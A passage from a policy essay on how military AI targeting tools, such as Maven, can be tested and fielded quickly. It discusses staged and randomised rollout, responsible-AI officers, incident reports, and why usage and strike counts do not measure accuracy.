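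Updates will be frequent, because the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy of January 2026 calls for new commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. If a full test with officers takes six weeks and a supplier releases a model every month, troops will always have stopped using the tested model by the time the results arrive. A workable compromise is to run each new version over the archived cases overnight and check how many errors it makes and in which kinds of cases. If the errors occur in different kinds of cases than before, a small group of officers tries the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. The manual already asks testers to support a way of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode.

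Incident reports add information missing from logs, such as an officer's account of why a wrong recommendation looked right. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that units appoint responsible-AI officers, much as they already run safety programmes. These officers would record software flaws and users' mistakes, report them to a higher authority and pass on lessons from elsewhere. CSET also wants operators in lethal roles to pass an exam, units to renew their certification regularly, and commanders to set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system.

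The weak point is independence, because a responsible-AI officer whose career depends on the commander will hesitate to report a fault when doing so would slow the commander's targeting. Direct access to the outside authority would help, as would protection for people who report their own mistakes. Without that protection, people will mostly report the mistakes of others. Even honest reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody files one when a recommendation is sound, so the log is still needed.

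### Can a war wait for the results?

The Department of War's strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University reports that Hegseth, when announcing the strategy, said such barriers were "now treated as operational risks".

A serious argument against lengthy testing before fielding is that delay can also kill people. If a tool would save two soldiers a month, 12 soldiers it could have saved would die during a six-month test. The staff procedures it would replace have seldom passed a validation test, so requiring one only of the new tool favours the old procedures for no good reason. A peacetime test may also miss whatever the enemy does next.

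Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, makes a weaker argument in *Written Statement for the Record*. He told a House subcommittee in May that the war with Iran was validating the department's approach and that "the question now is not whether it works". His evidence was that Maven and a related data platform had enabled more than 13,000 strikes and cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours, and that Maven had more than 50,000 users. These figures do not measure whether the strikes hit the right targets. Stanley also said that advanced AI is often more accurate than an analyst alone, but he gave no figure for this or for the accuracy of analysts and AI working together.

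Staged fielding collects evidence without withholding the software from every unit. In the first stage, the software works on live information but staff cannot see its output, so the people and the machine can each be scored on real cases without putting anyone at risk. Next, staff see the recommendations on a random half of shifts, starting with work in which mistakes are easy to reverse, such as supply. Staff use the software for decisions about targets near civilians only after the team has met a standard written in advance.

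No force can equip and train everyone at once, so some shifts will have to wait for the software, though commanders may object to denying half of them a useful tool. Drawing lots to decide who gets it next takes almost no time and avoids starting with the keenest units, which would probably have outperformed the others anyway.

Staged fielding would not replace planted errors. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, software with a 3% error rate would produce about ten wrong recommendations a day. If independent reviewers examined a tenth of the targets before each strike and spotted every error, they would find about one a day and need almost six months to collect the 174 in the earlier example. Reviewing every target would shorten this to 17 days but require many more analysts.

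The department's own strategy could accommodate much of this. It calls for continuous field experiments with feedback in days, and for measures of usage and "mission impact" on which funding for each system will largely depend. Usage is a poor measure because it rises when people rely on a system more, whether or not they should. The department could add the joint accuracy of human and machine, and the rate at which people follow the system's errors, to the monthly reports without halting the fielding of any system.

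The remaining difficulty is that validation takes time. The Minab school was hit on the first morning of the war, during a reported rush to supply targets, and no validation stage that began that day could have produced a result in time. A force would have to run its trials in peacetime exercises that include such a rush, with commanders under pressure to deliver a long target list by dawn and some entries out of date.
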